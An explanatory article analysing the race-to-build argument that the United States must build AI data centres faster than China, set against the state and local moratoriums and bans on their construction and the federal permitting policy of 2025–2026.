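# The race-to-build argument for AI data centres and its use against limits on their construction

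## AI data centres and the limits placed on them

The race-to-build argument is that a country must build computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) before a rival does, and so should not limit the construction of data centres. Politicians, officials and companies make it mostly in the United States, with China as the rival. They use it against the bans, pauses and conditions that states, counties and towns have placed on data centres, most of them in 2026.

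### What an AI data centre is

A data centre is a warehouse for computers. *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), Local Progress' guide for local officials who want to slow or stop data centre projects, lists the contents as servers, chips, storage and networking equipment, and reports that the newest buildings often cover more than a million square feet. Email and online banking have run on data centres for decades. An AI data centre differs mainly in its chips, which do very many simple calculations at once and draw far more power than ordinary ones. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute".

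Operators now pack this hardware densely into racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, a single rack is the size of a large refrigerator and can weigh more than a pick-up truck. By 2027 it could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, about as much per rack as 30 natural gas boilers produce, and the operator has to remove it. This cooling causes much of the water use and noise that neighbours complain about.

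Companies use the chips to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs a very large body of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them on one campus or a few closely linked ones. After training, the internal numbers stay fixed, and chips run the model to compute an answer whenever somebody uses it. Operators can spread that work over many sites.

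The IEA estimates that a simple text query now typically takes less electricity than a television uses over the same time. Making a video, working through a long chain of reasoning or carrying out a task with many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more. The same data centre can often both train and run models, but the difference matters when discussing a race, because training capacity affects who builds the best model, while capacity for running models affects how many people and firms can use it.

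Developers and officials usually state the size of a data centre in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts), which measure the rate at which the site can draw electricity. The power supply limits how many chips can run at once, and grid operators can use it to see the most electricity the site will demand. Floor area is a poor guide to how much computing goes on inside, and owners replace chips every few years. A 100-megawatt data centre can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to an IEA comparison in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The stated figure is a maximum, as operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

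Project Jupiter, which the software company Oracle is building in southern New Mexico, shows how large a current campus can be. The Colorado Sun (2026) put its planned power at 2,500 megawatts, which by the IEA's comparison would match the electricity use of 2.5 million households. Oracle plans to power the campus with fuel cells that run on methane, and its application allows for 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

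### How much electricity they use

Analysts measure annual electricity use in terawatt-hours, each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. Project Jupiter would use about 22 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously at full power. All the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

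The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by the end of the decade. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the figure from the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that it comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which projects where governments' present and declared policies lead. The agency's estimate has changed surprisingly little, from 945 terawatt-hours in April 2025 to 950 in April 2026, although five technology companies alone were set to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion the year before. The IEA said in April that shortages of grid connections, chips and memory make faster growth in the near term less likely, whatever the companies spend. Public limits are therefore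 one of several constraints on construction.

American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Pew cites a projection that this will rise by 133% by 2030, to roughly 426 terawatt-hours. The United States would then account for more than two fifths of the IEA's world figure, if both projections hold.

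Data centres strain local grids, though their few per cent of world electricity is probably not much for the world's power supply as a whole. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives the IEA's count of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of more than half a gigawatt each. Few local grids have that much to spare. The UN's economic commission for Europe warned in September that in many regions companies are building data centres much faster than the grids to supply them (Global Issues, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*, 2026). AI work is also hard for grids to handle because a site's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

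### Who can limit construction

A limit here means any public rule that stops, delays, caps or sets conditions on the building of data centres. The kind that draws most attention is a moratorium, which temporarily stops new construction or the issuing of permits for it. In the United States, several levels of government can impose limits, and their powers differ.

Congress could stop construction of AI data centres nationwide by passing a law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to do so, but it has not passed.

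States control many of the permits that a large site needs, and a governor can order state agencies to stop issuing them. New York's governor did so in July 2026 for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) describes the order as the first statewide pause. A legislature can also act, subject to the governor's veto. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A state can also refuse to sell or lease its own land for a data centre, though this does not affect projects on private land.

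The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the case for acting at state level in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*. It argues that a new data centre in one city can raise electricity bills for every customer in the utility's region, and that a pause in one county may push the project into the next.

Most limits are local, because cities, towns and counties usually decide what people may build on a given piece of land. They do this through zoning codes, which list the uses permitted in each district. Many codes don't list data centres. Boulder County's *DC-26-0003*, a file on a proposed change to the Colorado county's land use code, gives as the main concern that the code doesn't define data centres or specify where they may go and how large they may be. The county commissioners paused applications while staff drafted rules, and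 expressed interest in an outright ban.

That order of events is typical. A local moratorium usually lasts 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory of such measures, and officials use the time to study effects and write permanent rules. Outcomes vary. Groton, Connecticut, began with a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Some moratoriums respond to a particular proposal. In May 2026, the town board of Lysander, New York, voted for a six-month moratorium at a meeting where more than 350 residents turned out against a 300-megawatt project, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. Others are precautionary, such as the one in Larimer County, also in Colorado, which the county extended to August 2026 although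 nobody had applied to build there.

Local governments have limited power over data centres. Larimer County's zoning applies only outside incorporated cities and towns. Denver's pause exempted operating data centres and construction that already had permits, including a disputed CoreSite project, News From The States reported. In some places residents vote on limits directly, as they did in November 2026. Local governments get their zoning powers from the state, which can generally take them back. When a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules, lawyers call it preemption.

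Electric utilities and grid operators also control whether and when a project can connect to the grid. Projects wait in an interconnection queue, and where the grid is short of capacity, the utility or the state commission that regulates it can stop accepting large new customers. The IEA suggests a milder limit, the "non-firm" connection, under which a data centre is connected sooner but accepts cuts in supply when the grid is short of power. Developers can also try to avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas on site. The agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plant may serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. On-site generation is expensive because a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand.

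Finally, legislators and utility commissions can leave construction alone and decide who pays for it. Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act, signed in May 2026, makes data centres pay for their own energy upgrades, according to S&P Global. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a pledge at the White House to cover their own power and grid costs, but the pledge is voluntary. Payment rules are limits only in a broad sense, and they have support that moratoriums lack, including from some Republicans in Congress who otherwise oppose restrictions.

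### Why residents object

The Colorado Municipal League's *Data Centers* cites Pew figures showing that 42% of Americans live within five miles of an existing or planned data centre. Electricity bills are a leading complaint. The IEA says new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare power. Residents also object to water use, air pollution and noise, and Commissioner Ashley Stolzmann raised concerns about roads and public safety when Boulder County (2026) announced its pause. In farming regions, land is also a concern. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, called for a pause on very large data centres until the state had assessed the effects on its infrastructure, communities and "agricultural economy", according to NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026). Secrecy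 makes these concerns worse. Some developers have officials sign non-disclosure agreements, and The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing* describes residents who hear of a project only after construction has begun. Opposition to AI itself is common among campaigners, but Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found it almost entirely absent from state bills, which treat data centres as physical installations whatever they compute.

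### How many limits there are

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban on data centres by 7 October 2026, according to the most recent national count, by the broadcaster Scripps News (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026).

An opinion piece of September 2026 gave a lower number, more than 300 communities in 44 states. The 300 matches a tally in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), which reported on 30 June that local governments had adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent measures since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026 and most heavily in the Midwest and South. That tally was probably out of date by September. The 44 states are harder to trace. *Moratorium Nation* listed 222 measures in 30 states in the spring, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton,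 2026) said in August only that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

Trackers' totals differ partly because they count different things. In the same spring, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* cited a tracker that listed 69 jurisdictions. Fifty had active bans and four had permanent ones; the rest included proposals and bans that had lapsed. *Moratorium Nation* goes back to 2018 and includes pauses on cryptocurrency mining. The figure of nearly 500 covers every community that has passed a measure, so it may well include pauses that have since expired.

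None of these numbers measures how much construction the limits have stopped. Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. A pause adopted that early adds to the count without delaying any proposed project.

State legislatures, like the towns, have moved towards limiting data centres, though they have halted construction less often. Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new ones in statehouses and Congress in the year to August 2026. Two or three years ago, many legislators were competing to attract data centres with tax breaks. About 32% of the 308 bills in Bernard's earlier set introduced or increased incentives. Among 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, the share was 11%, while almost 90% sought to address or investigate the problems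 that data centres bring, or were at least less favourable to them. At least 14 states considered a moratorium, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

By the end of July 2026, just 47 of these bills had become law, none of them federal. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives and twelve called for studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, both dating from April 2025.

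## What the argument says

People who make the race-to-build argument seldom set it out in full. Written out, it has five premises:

1. More compute gives a country more capable AI, or AI that more people and firms use (the compute premise).
2. Being ahead in AI brings large and lasting gains, or being behind brings grave danger (the stakes premise).
3. The rival will take the lead unless the country keeps building (the rival premise).
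4. Limits on data centres at home would cut the country's compute by enough to matter (the capacity premise).
5. No less costly means would protect the lead (the no-alternative premise).

The conclusion is that governments should reject such limits, or override the ones already in force.

The argument needs all five premises. Even if China is about to overtake the United States, a county's ban makes no difference to the race if every project it turns away is built in the next county, because national compute stays about the same. And if a ban would substantially reduce national compute, but tighter export controls (legal restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad) would protect the lead with fewer drawbacks, then the race is a reason to tighten export controls rather than lift the ban.

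The higher the stakes, the smaller the loss of compute that is "enough to matter". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has called losing the AI race a bigger "existential threat" than climate change, according to E&E News' *Burgum*. Someone who believes that will reject even a small loss of compute, probably without asking exactly how large it is. But a limit that has no effect on national compute doesn't hurt the country's position in the race, however high the stakes are.

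Official statements mostly supply the argument's premises about compute and stakes. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*, Babin told a House science committee hearing that data centres are at the core of AI because they train the models, and that America must beat China to remain the world's leading innovator. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises the winner overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

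Opinion articles tend to add the rival and capacity premises. The Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* argues that China will not pause while America debates, and that a halt would send investment and talent elsewhere. Another Examiner article, *Build the cloud here, or China will there*, applies the same argument to any rule that makes building harder.

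### What there is to win

The race-to-build argument changes depending on what the race is meant to win, and sources disagree about that. The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. Lawfare objects that the space race had a clear end, a flag on the Moon, and that the AI race has none. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to invent one very powerful system with a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong one. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* identifies five races with China, including the sprint, and finds the American position far more precarious in the other four.

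In the most dramatic version, the prize goes to whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning in order to reject it. They find four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world.
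- Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing for AGI already, or probably will.

The advantage is supposed to arise because AGI could do most or all human labour. Large groups of AGI systems would speed up technological progress and economic growth, which would in turn lead to military superiority. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation alongside President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

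The four assumptions don't mention data centres, so an advocate who applies them to a town's zoning code also needs the compute and capacity premises. If AGI is near and the winner takes everything, a few months could decide who wins, so a one-year pause would be serious. That holds mainly for the campuses that train frontier models, and much less for a building that hosts email. The stakes premise also has to hold in an extreme form, because a decisive advantage requires a very fast leap in military capability. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if powerful AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves.

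Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for this version's no-alternative premise as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races, though only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. An agreement to hold back would be fragile, since either side gains by breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the ranking because they think a race endangers the winner too.

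Other advocates want America's armed forces to keep up with China's. The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* argues that AI will shape warfare, cyber defence and intelligence gathering, all of which need massive computing power. On this view, developing the technology first matters less than using it well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany adopted more systematically in the Second. The military version of the argument assumes only that China is arming with AI and that American forces need compute to match it. It doesn't require AGI or a point at which the race is won. The capacity premise is harder to support here, though, because a government could reserve existing data centres for its forces while a town bans new ones. An advocate would have to show that military needs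 exceed what such a reserve could supply.

In *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, an April 2026 column, Kimball, the communications manager of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, argues that the race is for world markets. Kimball wants the world's developers to build on American platforms, and cites two cases as warnings. Microsoft's Windows Phone arrived too late, when developers already had other platforms with huge numbers of users. In 5G, the mobile standard, the Chinese company Huawei took the lead, and China won concessions from countries that wanted the equipment. Kimball argues that a moratorium would interrupt a cycle in which better chips lead to better models and applications, these raise demand for infrastructure, and the investment pays for better chips.

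Kimball concedes that under a moratorium AI would keep growing both in the United States and abroad, though American growth would be slower and more expensive. Kimball also accepts that winning will eventually take more than data centres, including AI built into mobile phone masts. The capacity premise therefore becomes a claim about cost and speed. The market version of the argument also has to connect data centres at home to sales abroad. Kimball argues that hardware proven in America is easier to export, which seems reasonable but gives little indication of how many American sites are needed to prove it.

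Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race has a defined goal and that there is no such thing as a GDP race, so they would not call this a race. A country that falls behind in a market may also catch up later. An advocate of the market version therefore has to explain why the gains would last. Kimball answers that developers stay on the platforms that already have the users.

The last of the American versions concerns who will control powerful AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two leading AI companies, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. The fear is that an authoritarian regime would use AI to control its own population and then extend that control abroad. This version is usually combined with one of the others, because it explains why a Chinese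 victory would be bad but not how China might win. It also gives people outside the United States a reason to want an American lead. It needs the extra premise that the winning democracy would keep its AI under democratic control. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who opposes a moratorium because of China, did not take this for granted in March 2026, when he objected to letting the defense secretary alone decide whether AI tools may be used for total surveillance of Americans.

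### Countries that are not in front

Britain and the members of the European Union have little prospect of leading in AI, so the argument there has to be about dependence. A country without its own compute must rent it from foreign companies, which can raise the price, and foreign governments may be able to cut off the supply. The premise about a rival changes the most, because Britain can be dependent without any country overtaking it, and the supplier it worries about may well be American.

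Building data centres at home is only a partial answer to this fear. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes full control of the technology as implausible for virtually every state outside the United States and China, because there are chokepoints and near monopolies at every layer. A data centre in Kent or Bavaria full of American chips, running an American model for an American operator, leaves most of the dependence in place. The compute premise therefore needs to specify who owns and supplies the compute. The capacity premise is easier to defend than in the United States, because a project that one small country rejects can more easily be built across a border.

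### Jobs, taxes and growth

Hardly anyone makes the race-to-build argument by itself. Burgum warned that America must beat China while responding to Trump's praise of data centre jobs and tax revenue, according to Fox News' *US must secure victory in AI race with China, Burgum says*. The economic arguments are separate, because a county can want construction work and property tax revenue, and may be right to, whether or not China is building data centres.

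The two arguments conflict over relocation. Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026) reports Trump's complaint that New York's pause on permits would drive jobs and tax revenue to other states. If that happens, New York loses money, but the United States keeps the computing capacity. The complaint is a decent argument against the pause from New York's point of view, but it undercuts the capacity premise, which holds only if the projects are cancelled, badly delayed or moved abroad.

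Economic growth is harder to separate from the race argument, because economic leadership is one of the things advocates want to win. Growth is part of the race argument only when the aim is to grow faster than another country. Cheaper medicine or a more productive factory is worth having even if China has it too, so a case for data centres based on those benefits doesn't depend on having a rival.

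### A full example

Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, are former senators who advise the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. Roll Call published their opinion article, *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), on 21 September, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The argument opens with the senators' premise that leadership in AI will determine the economic and military balance of power for decades. They state this without arguing for it, and treat the economic and military claims as one.

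Two figures are used to support the premise about a rival. China's new five-year plan sets a target of $1.4 trillion for its AI industry, and the country is preparing to double its data centre capacity by 2030. These figures suggest that China is building fast, but they don't show that it will take the lead, which depends on where the two countries start and how fast America builds. In the projection that Pew cites, American data centres' electricity use also more than doubles by 2030.

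*Energy supply is the key to the AI race with China*, an earlier article by the same two authors in FedScoop, goes further on this point. They write that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and that 83% of Chinese companies use generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. They blame this gap in use on America's power supply. But they also ask Congress to "maintain" the American advantage in chips and compute, so they evidently think the United States is still ahead there.

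To support the capacity premise, Roll Call's article relies on the probably outdated count of more than 300 communities in 44 states. It also cites New York's pause, moratoriums or bans in one in five Georgia counties, a halt to new grid connections in Texas while regulators audit the backlog, and nearly 2,000 state bills regulating AI, though the bills mostly concern subjects other than data centre construction. The article doesn't estimate how many megawatts all these measures have stopped, yet it calls outright bans an "existential threat" to competitiveness and national security.

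The senators then write that "a ban here does not stop AI from being built" and only means that communities forfeit construction jobs and tax revenue. The word "here" is ambiguous. If "here" is a town and the project moves to another American town, the country keeps the computing capacity and the threat to national security disappears. If "here" is the whole United States, the sentence fits the argument better, but local bans don't add up to a national one. The senators may have meant both.

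The senators assume the compute premise, describing data centres as the infrastructure American AI requires. In their case against bans, they omit the no-alternative premise and don't consider export controls or an agreement with China, although a meeting between the two countries' presidents prompted the article. In much of the middle of the article, they respond to residents instead, citing water recycling, the companies' pledge to pay for their own power, union work for electricians and a $115 million training programme at Meta. These points don't depend on whether China has data centres.

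### Three remarks from March 2026

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill for a national moratorium on 25 March 2026, and the best-known short versions of the argument date from around then.

Asked about a moratorium that day, Warner said it "would be idiocy" and "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*. The second remark combines the rival premise with the capacity premise. Warner presumably meant quicker relative to the United States, since an American pause would not obviously make Chinese builders faster. Warner left the compute and no-alternative premises unstated, and the stakes premise appears only as the assumption that a quicker China is bad. Warner also called it ridiculous to think anyone could put the genie back in the bottle. This is a separate argument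 that stopping AI is futile, which would apply even without a Chinese rival.

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote on X that "A moratorium is China First". The full post, which Fox News reprinted, says that America must build the "chassis" of AI and can adopt "appropriate guardrails" without "handing the win on AI to China". Fetterman states the rival premise and, with the word "win", a version of the stakes premise. He assumes the other premises. His mention of guardrails leaves room for rules on AI, and perhaps on data centres, that fall short of a moratorium.

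Burgum's version is the most sweeping. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 1 April that the secretary had recently likened a moratorium to "a complete capitulation" to China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that he warned of a "surrender flag" and that Fetterman agreed. Capitulation means giving up the whole contest, so the comparison takes the capacity premise to its extreme. But a moratorium on construction leaves existing data centres running, so the comparison works only if the lead depends almost entirely on what the country builds next. Burgum gave no reason to think so in the reported remarks.

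Sanders answered the China objection by arguing that American and Chinese leaders should meet and agree on limits. His answer disputed the premise that there is no alternative, a premise none of the three had mentioned.

### How much the conclusion rules out

All three remarks were about a national moratorium, the case in which the capacity premise is strongest, because a developer would have nowhere else in the country to go. The argument is weaker against smaller measures. It counts against a one-year pause in New York only if developers can't build in Ohio or Texas instead, or if moving would itself cause a damaging delay. A town's zoning vote matters to the race only if the site is hard to replace, perhaps because it has a rare grid connection. A rule that makes data centres pay for their own power doesn't directly stop construction, and it reduces compute only if the cost deters developers.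 The largest companies have already pledged to pay it.

Politicians draw these distinctions. After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists possible allies, most of whom want less. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants a statewide one that would exempt projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure they need, and Trump said he would have signed it. Everett (2026) reports in *Britt* that the Alabama Republican Katie Britt also wants Congress to turn the companies' cost pledge into law.

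A person can accept every premise about China and still support most of these measures. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) suggests that foreign adversaries are stirring up the opposition, but concedes that not every data centre belongs in every community and calls for "smart standards and careful oversight, not blanket bans".

Those who want Washington to override states and towns reply that small limits add up, so a ban that is trivial in one town matters if 500 towns adopt it. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* argues that a "patchwork of state moratoriums and weaponized local zoning" will undo whatever the federal government does to speed up construction, so Congress should preempt contradictory state rules. This is a fair point in principle, and it makes the capacity premise a claim about the combined effect of all the limits. To support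 that claim, an advocate would have to estimate how much compute the limits together remove from the country after blocked projects have moved elsewhere.

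## Who makes the argument and how it entered federal policy

Advocates made the race-to-build argument before most of today's data centre bans existed. In 2024 they worried mainly about scarce electricity, slow permits and the temptation for developers to build abroad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its fullest early form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected a country with a clear lead to gain a decisive military advantage. He projected from the growth of past training runs that in about 2030 a single cluster of chips could cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He argued that America had enough natural gas to power such clusters, but that regulation and climate commitments stood in the way. If companies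 built them in the Middle East instead, he warned, a dictatorship could steal the models or seize the chips. Aschenbrenner was also very worried about theft from American laboratories, so he did not think construction alone would protect a lead.

Altman wrote a shorter version for general readers, *Who will control the future of AI?*, which the Washington Post published in July 2024. He argued for democratic control of AI and warned that the American lead was not guaranteed. He proposed building more data centres and power plants, along with measures on security, trade and international norms.

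### Biden's order and Stargate

President Joe Biden, a Democrat, brought the argument into federal policy on data centres on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He did so through an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) links AI to military capability, intelligence and cybersecurity in its statement of purpose, and calls for building fast enough to lead "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead". The statement names no country. It also raises a concern more familiar from Europe, about coming to depend on other countries' infrastructure. The White House's press release, *President Biden Issues Executive Order* (2025), called domestic construction a "national security imperative".

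Biden told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for frontier data centres. They had until the end of February. The aim was to finish permitting by the end of 2025 and have the data centres running by the end of 2027. He also told the Interior Department to find more land for clean power plants to supply the data centres.

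Biden's guiding principles for this construction required that new clean generation match the new demand, that companies pay for the infrastructure, and that energy costs not rise for other customers. They also called for high labour standards and "strong community support". Biden therefore used the race as a reason to build under conditions, some of which resemble what residents and state legislators now ask for.

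A week later President Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank at the White House, where they announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American AI data centres. OpenAI puts the planned capacity at 10 gigawatts. The day before, Scientific American reported, Trump had called for an energy emergency, citing an "inadequate and intermittent energy supply" and the needs of new technology. Burgum, then awaiting confirmation as interior secretary, told senators that people did not understand what was coming with "this AI battle", and suggested that "clean coal" could help meet the demand. Within days of Biden's order, the new administration was using AI to argue for fossil fuels rather than for clean power, as Biden had.

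### The July 2025 plan and permitting order

On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan's infrastructure chapter gives rivalry with China as a reason to build, and says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Trump signed an order on data centre permits the same day. *Watt's Next?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists it as one of three AI-related orders. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the permitting order puts the infrastructure chapter into effect.

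In the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which never mentions China, Trump promises projects that will "vault the United States further into the lead" in technologies essential to national security, prosperity and science. The wording implies that the United States is already ahead.

A data centre falls under the order if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, whether to train models or to run them. Biden's search for federal sites had concerned frontier data centres, so Trump's order reaches much further down. It also covers what data centres depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, coal and nuclear equipment, and chip factories. To qualify for help, a project needs to meet only one of four tests:

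- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- The project adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- The project protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it.

An AI data centre large enough to fall under the order will normally pass the second test. The other tests matter more for power lines and factories. The fourth gives four cabinet members wide discretion.

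Much of the order concerns environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including many permits and loans, before going ahead. Trump told agencies to find more "categorical exclusions", classes of action that need no detailed study because they normally do little harm. He also told them to presume that they don't control a project if the government covers less than half of its cost, in which case the funding alone doesn't require a NEPA review. A $2 billion data centre could therefore take a $900 million federal loan without a NEPA review of the loan, though it might still need a review for a federal permit.

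Other provisions deal with wildlife, water and pollution. Wildlife agencies are to carry out a single Endangered Species Act review of ten years of common building work on federal sites, which should save time on individual projects. The Army is to consider a standard nationwide permit for data centre work that affects wetlands and rivers. The Environmental Protection Agency is to change its air, water and toxic-waste rules where this would speed up permits, and to identify polluted industrial land that developers could reuse. A federal permitting council can publish a project's review schedule online and move the project into an existing fast-track programme.

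Trump's order also opened federal land to data centres. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorise building on sites they select, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases. The order does not specify how much land or how many sites. It directs the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

The order loosens only federal rules, so it does not cancel a town's moratorium. Federal land is a partial exception, because a developer who builds there may avoid local zoning altogether. The administration tried to override state limits through other measures.

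Trump's permitting order also revoked Biden's. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant part of the federal code, lists Biden's order as revoked and Trump's as its replacement. The AI Now Institute treats Trump's order as current policy and wants Congress to reassert its authority over the subsidies. The faster permits therefore appear to remain in force in late 2026. Biden's principles on clean power, labour and community support no longer apply, and Trump's order contains no equivalent.

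### What the companies asked for

Shortly before the plan came out, Anthropic published a detailed set of requests in *Build AI in America* (2025). The paper estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. It supports this estimate with several outside forecasts, including one that put AI's worldwide needs that year at 117 gigawatts. The United States already accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use, and Anthropic argues that the country must keep pace with global growth to remain at the frontier.

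The 50-gigawatt figure therefore combines a forecast of demand with a judgement that America should keep roughly its present share. It doesn't show how much of its lead America would lose with 40 gigawatts.

Anthropic's breakdown of the total is more useful for judging local bans. The company expected a single training run to need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. With a handful of American companies competing, frontier training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, or four or five sites of 5 gigawatts each. Most of the remaining capacity would run models for users from smaller data centres around the country. A local ban could matter a great deal if it stopped one of the training sites, but probably not if it stopped one of the many smaller data centres.

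The company also calculated that a site due to operate by 2028 would need its approvals by 2026, because it expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build. State and local zoning, federal reviews and grid connections can each take years. This timetable is a better reason to worry about a one-year pause than general claims that China is moving faster, but it applies only to the largest projects and only if the 2028 date is decisive.

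Anthropic proposed that the government lease military and Energy Department land to developers, which it said had the advantage of "avoiding the need for state and local zoning". It also wanted broader environmental reviews to replace repeated ones, and suggested that the government could require utilities to connect projects critical to national security. The company contrasted American delays with Chinese construction permits, which typically take three to six months, but added that the United States should not copy China's approach. Trump's order opened the same kinds of federal land, but Biden had chosen them six months earlier, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic shaped the order.

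OpenAI concentrated on electricity. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper OpenAI published in September, describes an "Electron Gap" with China. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, used the phrase in a letter of 27 October to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and he asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI repeated the request, with the slogan "Electrons are the new oil", in *Seizing the AI opportunity*, which it wrote for the public.

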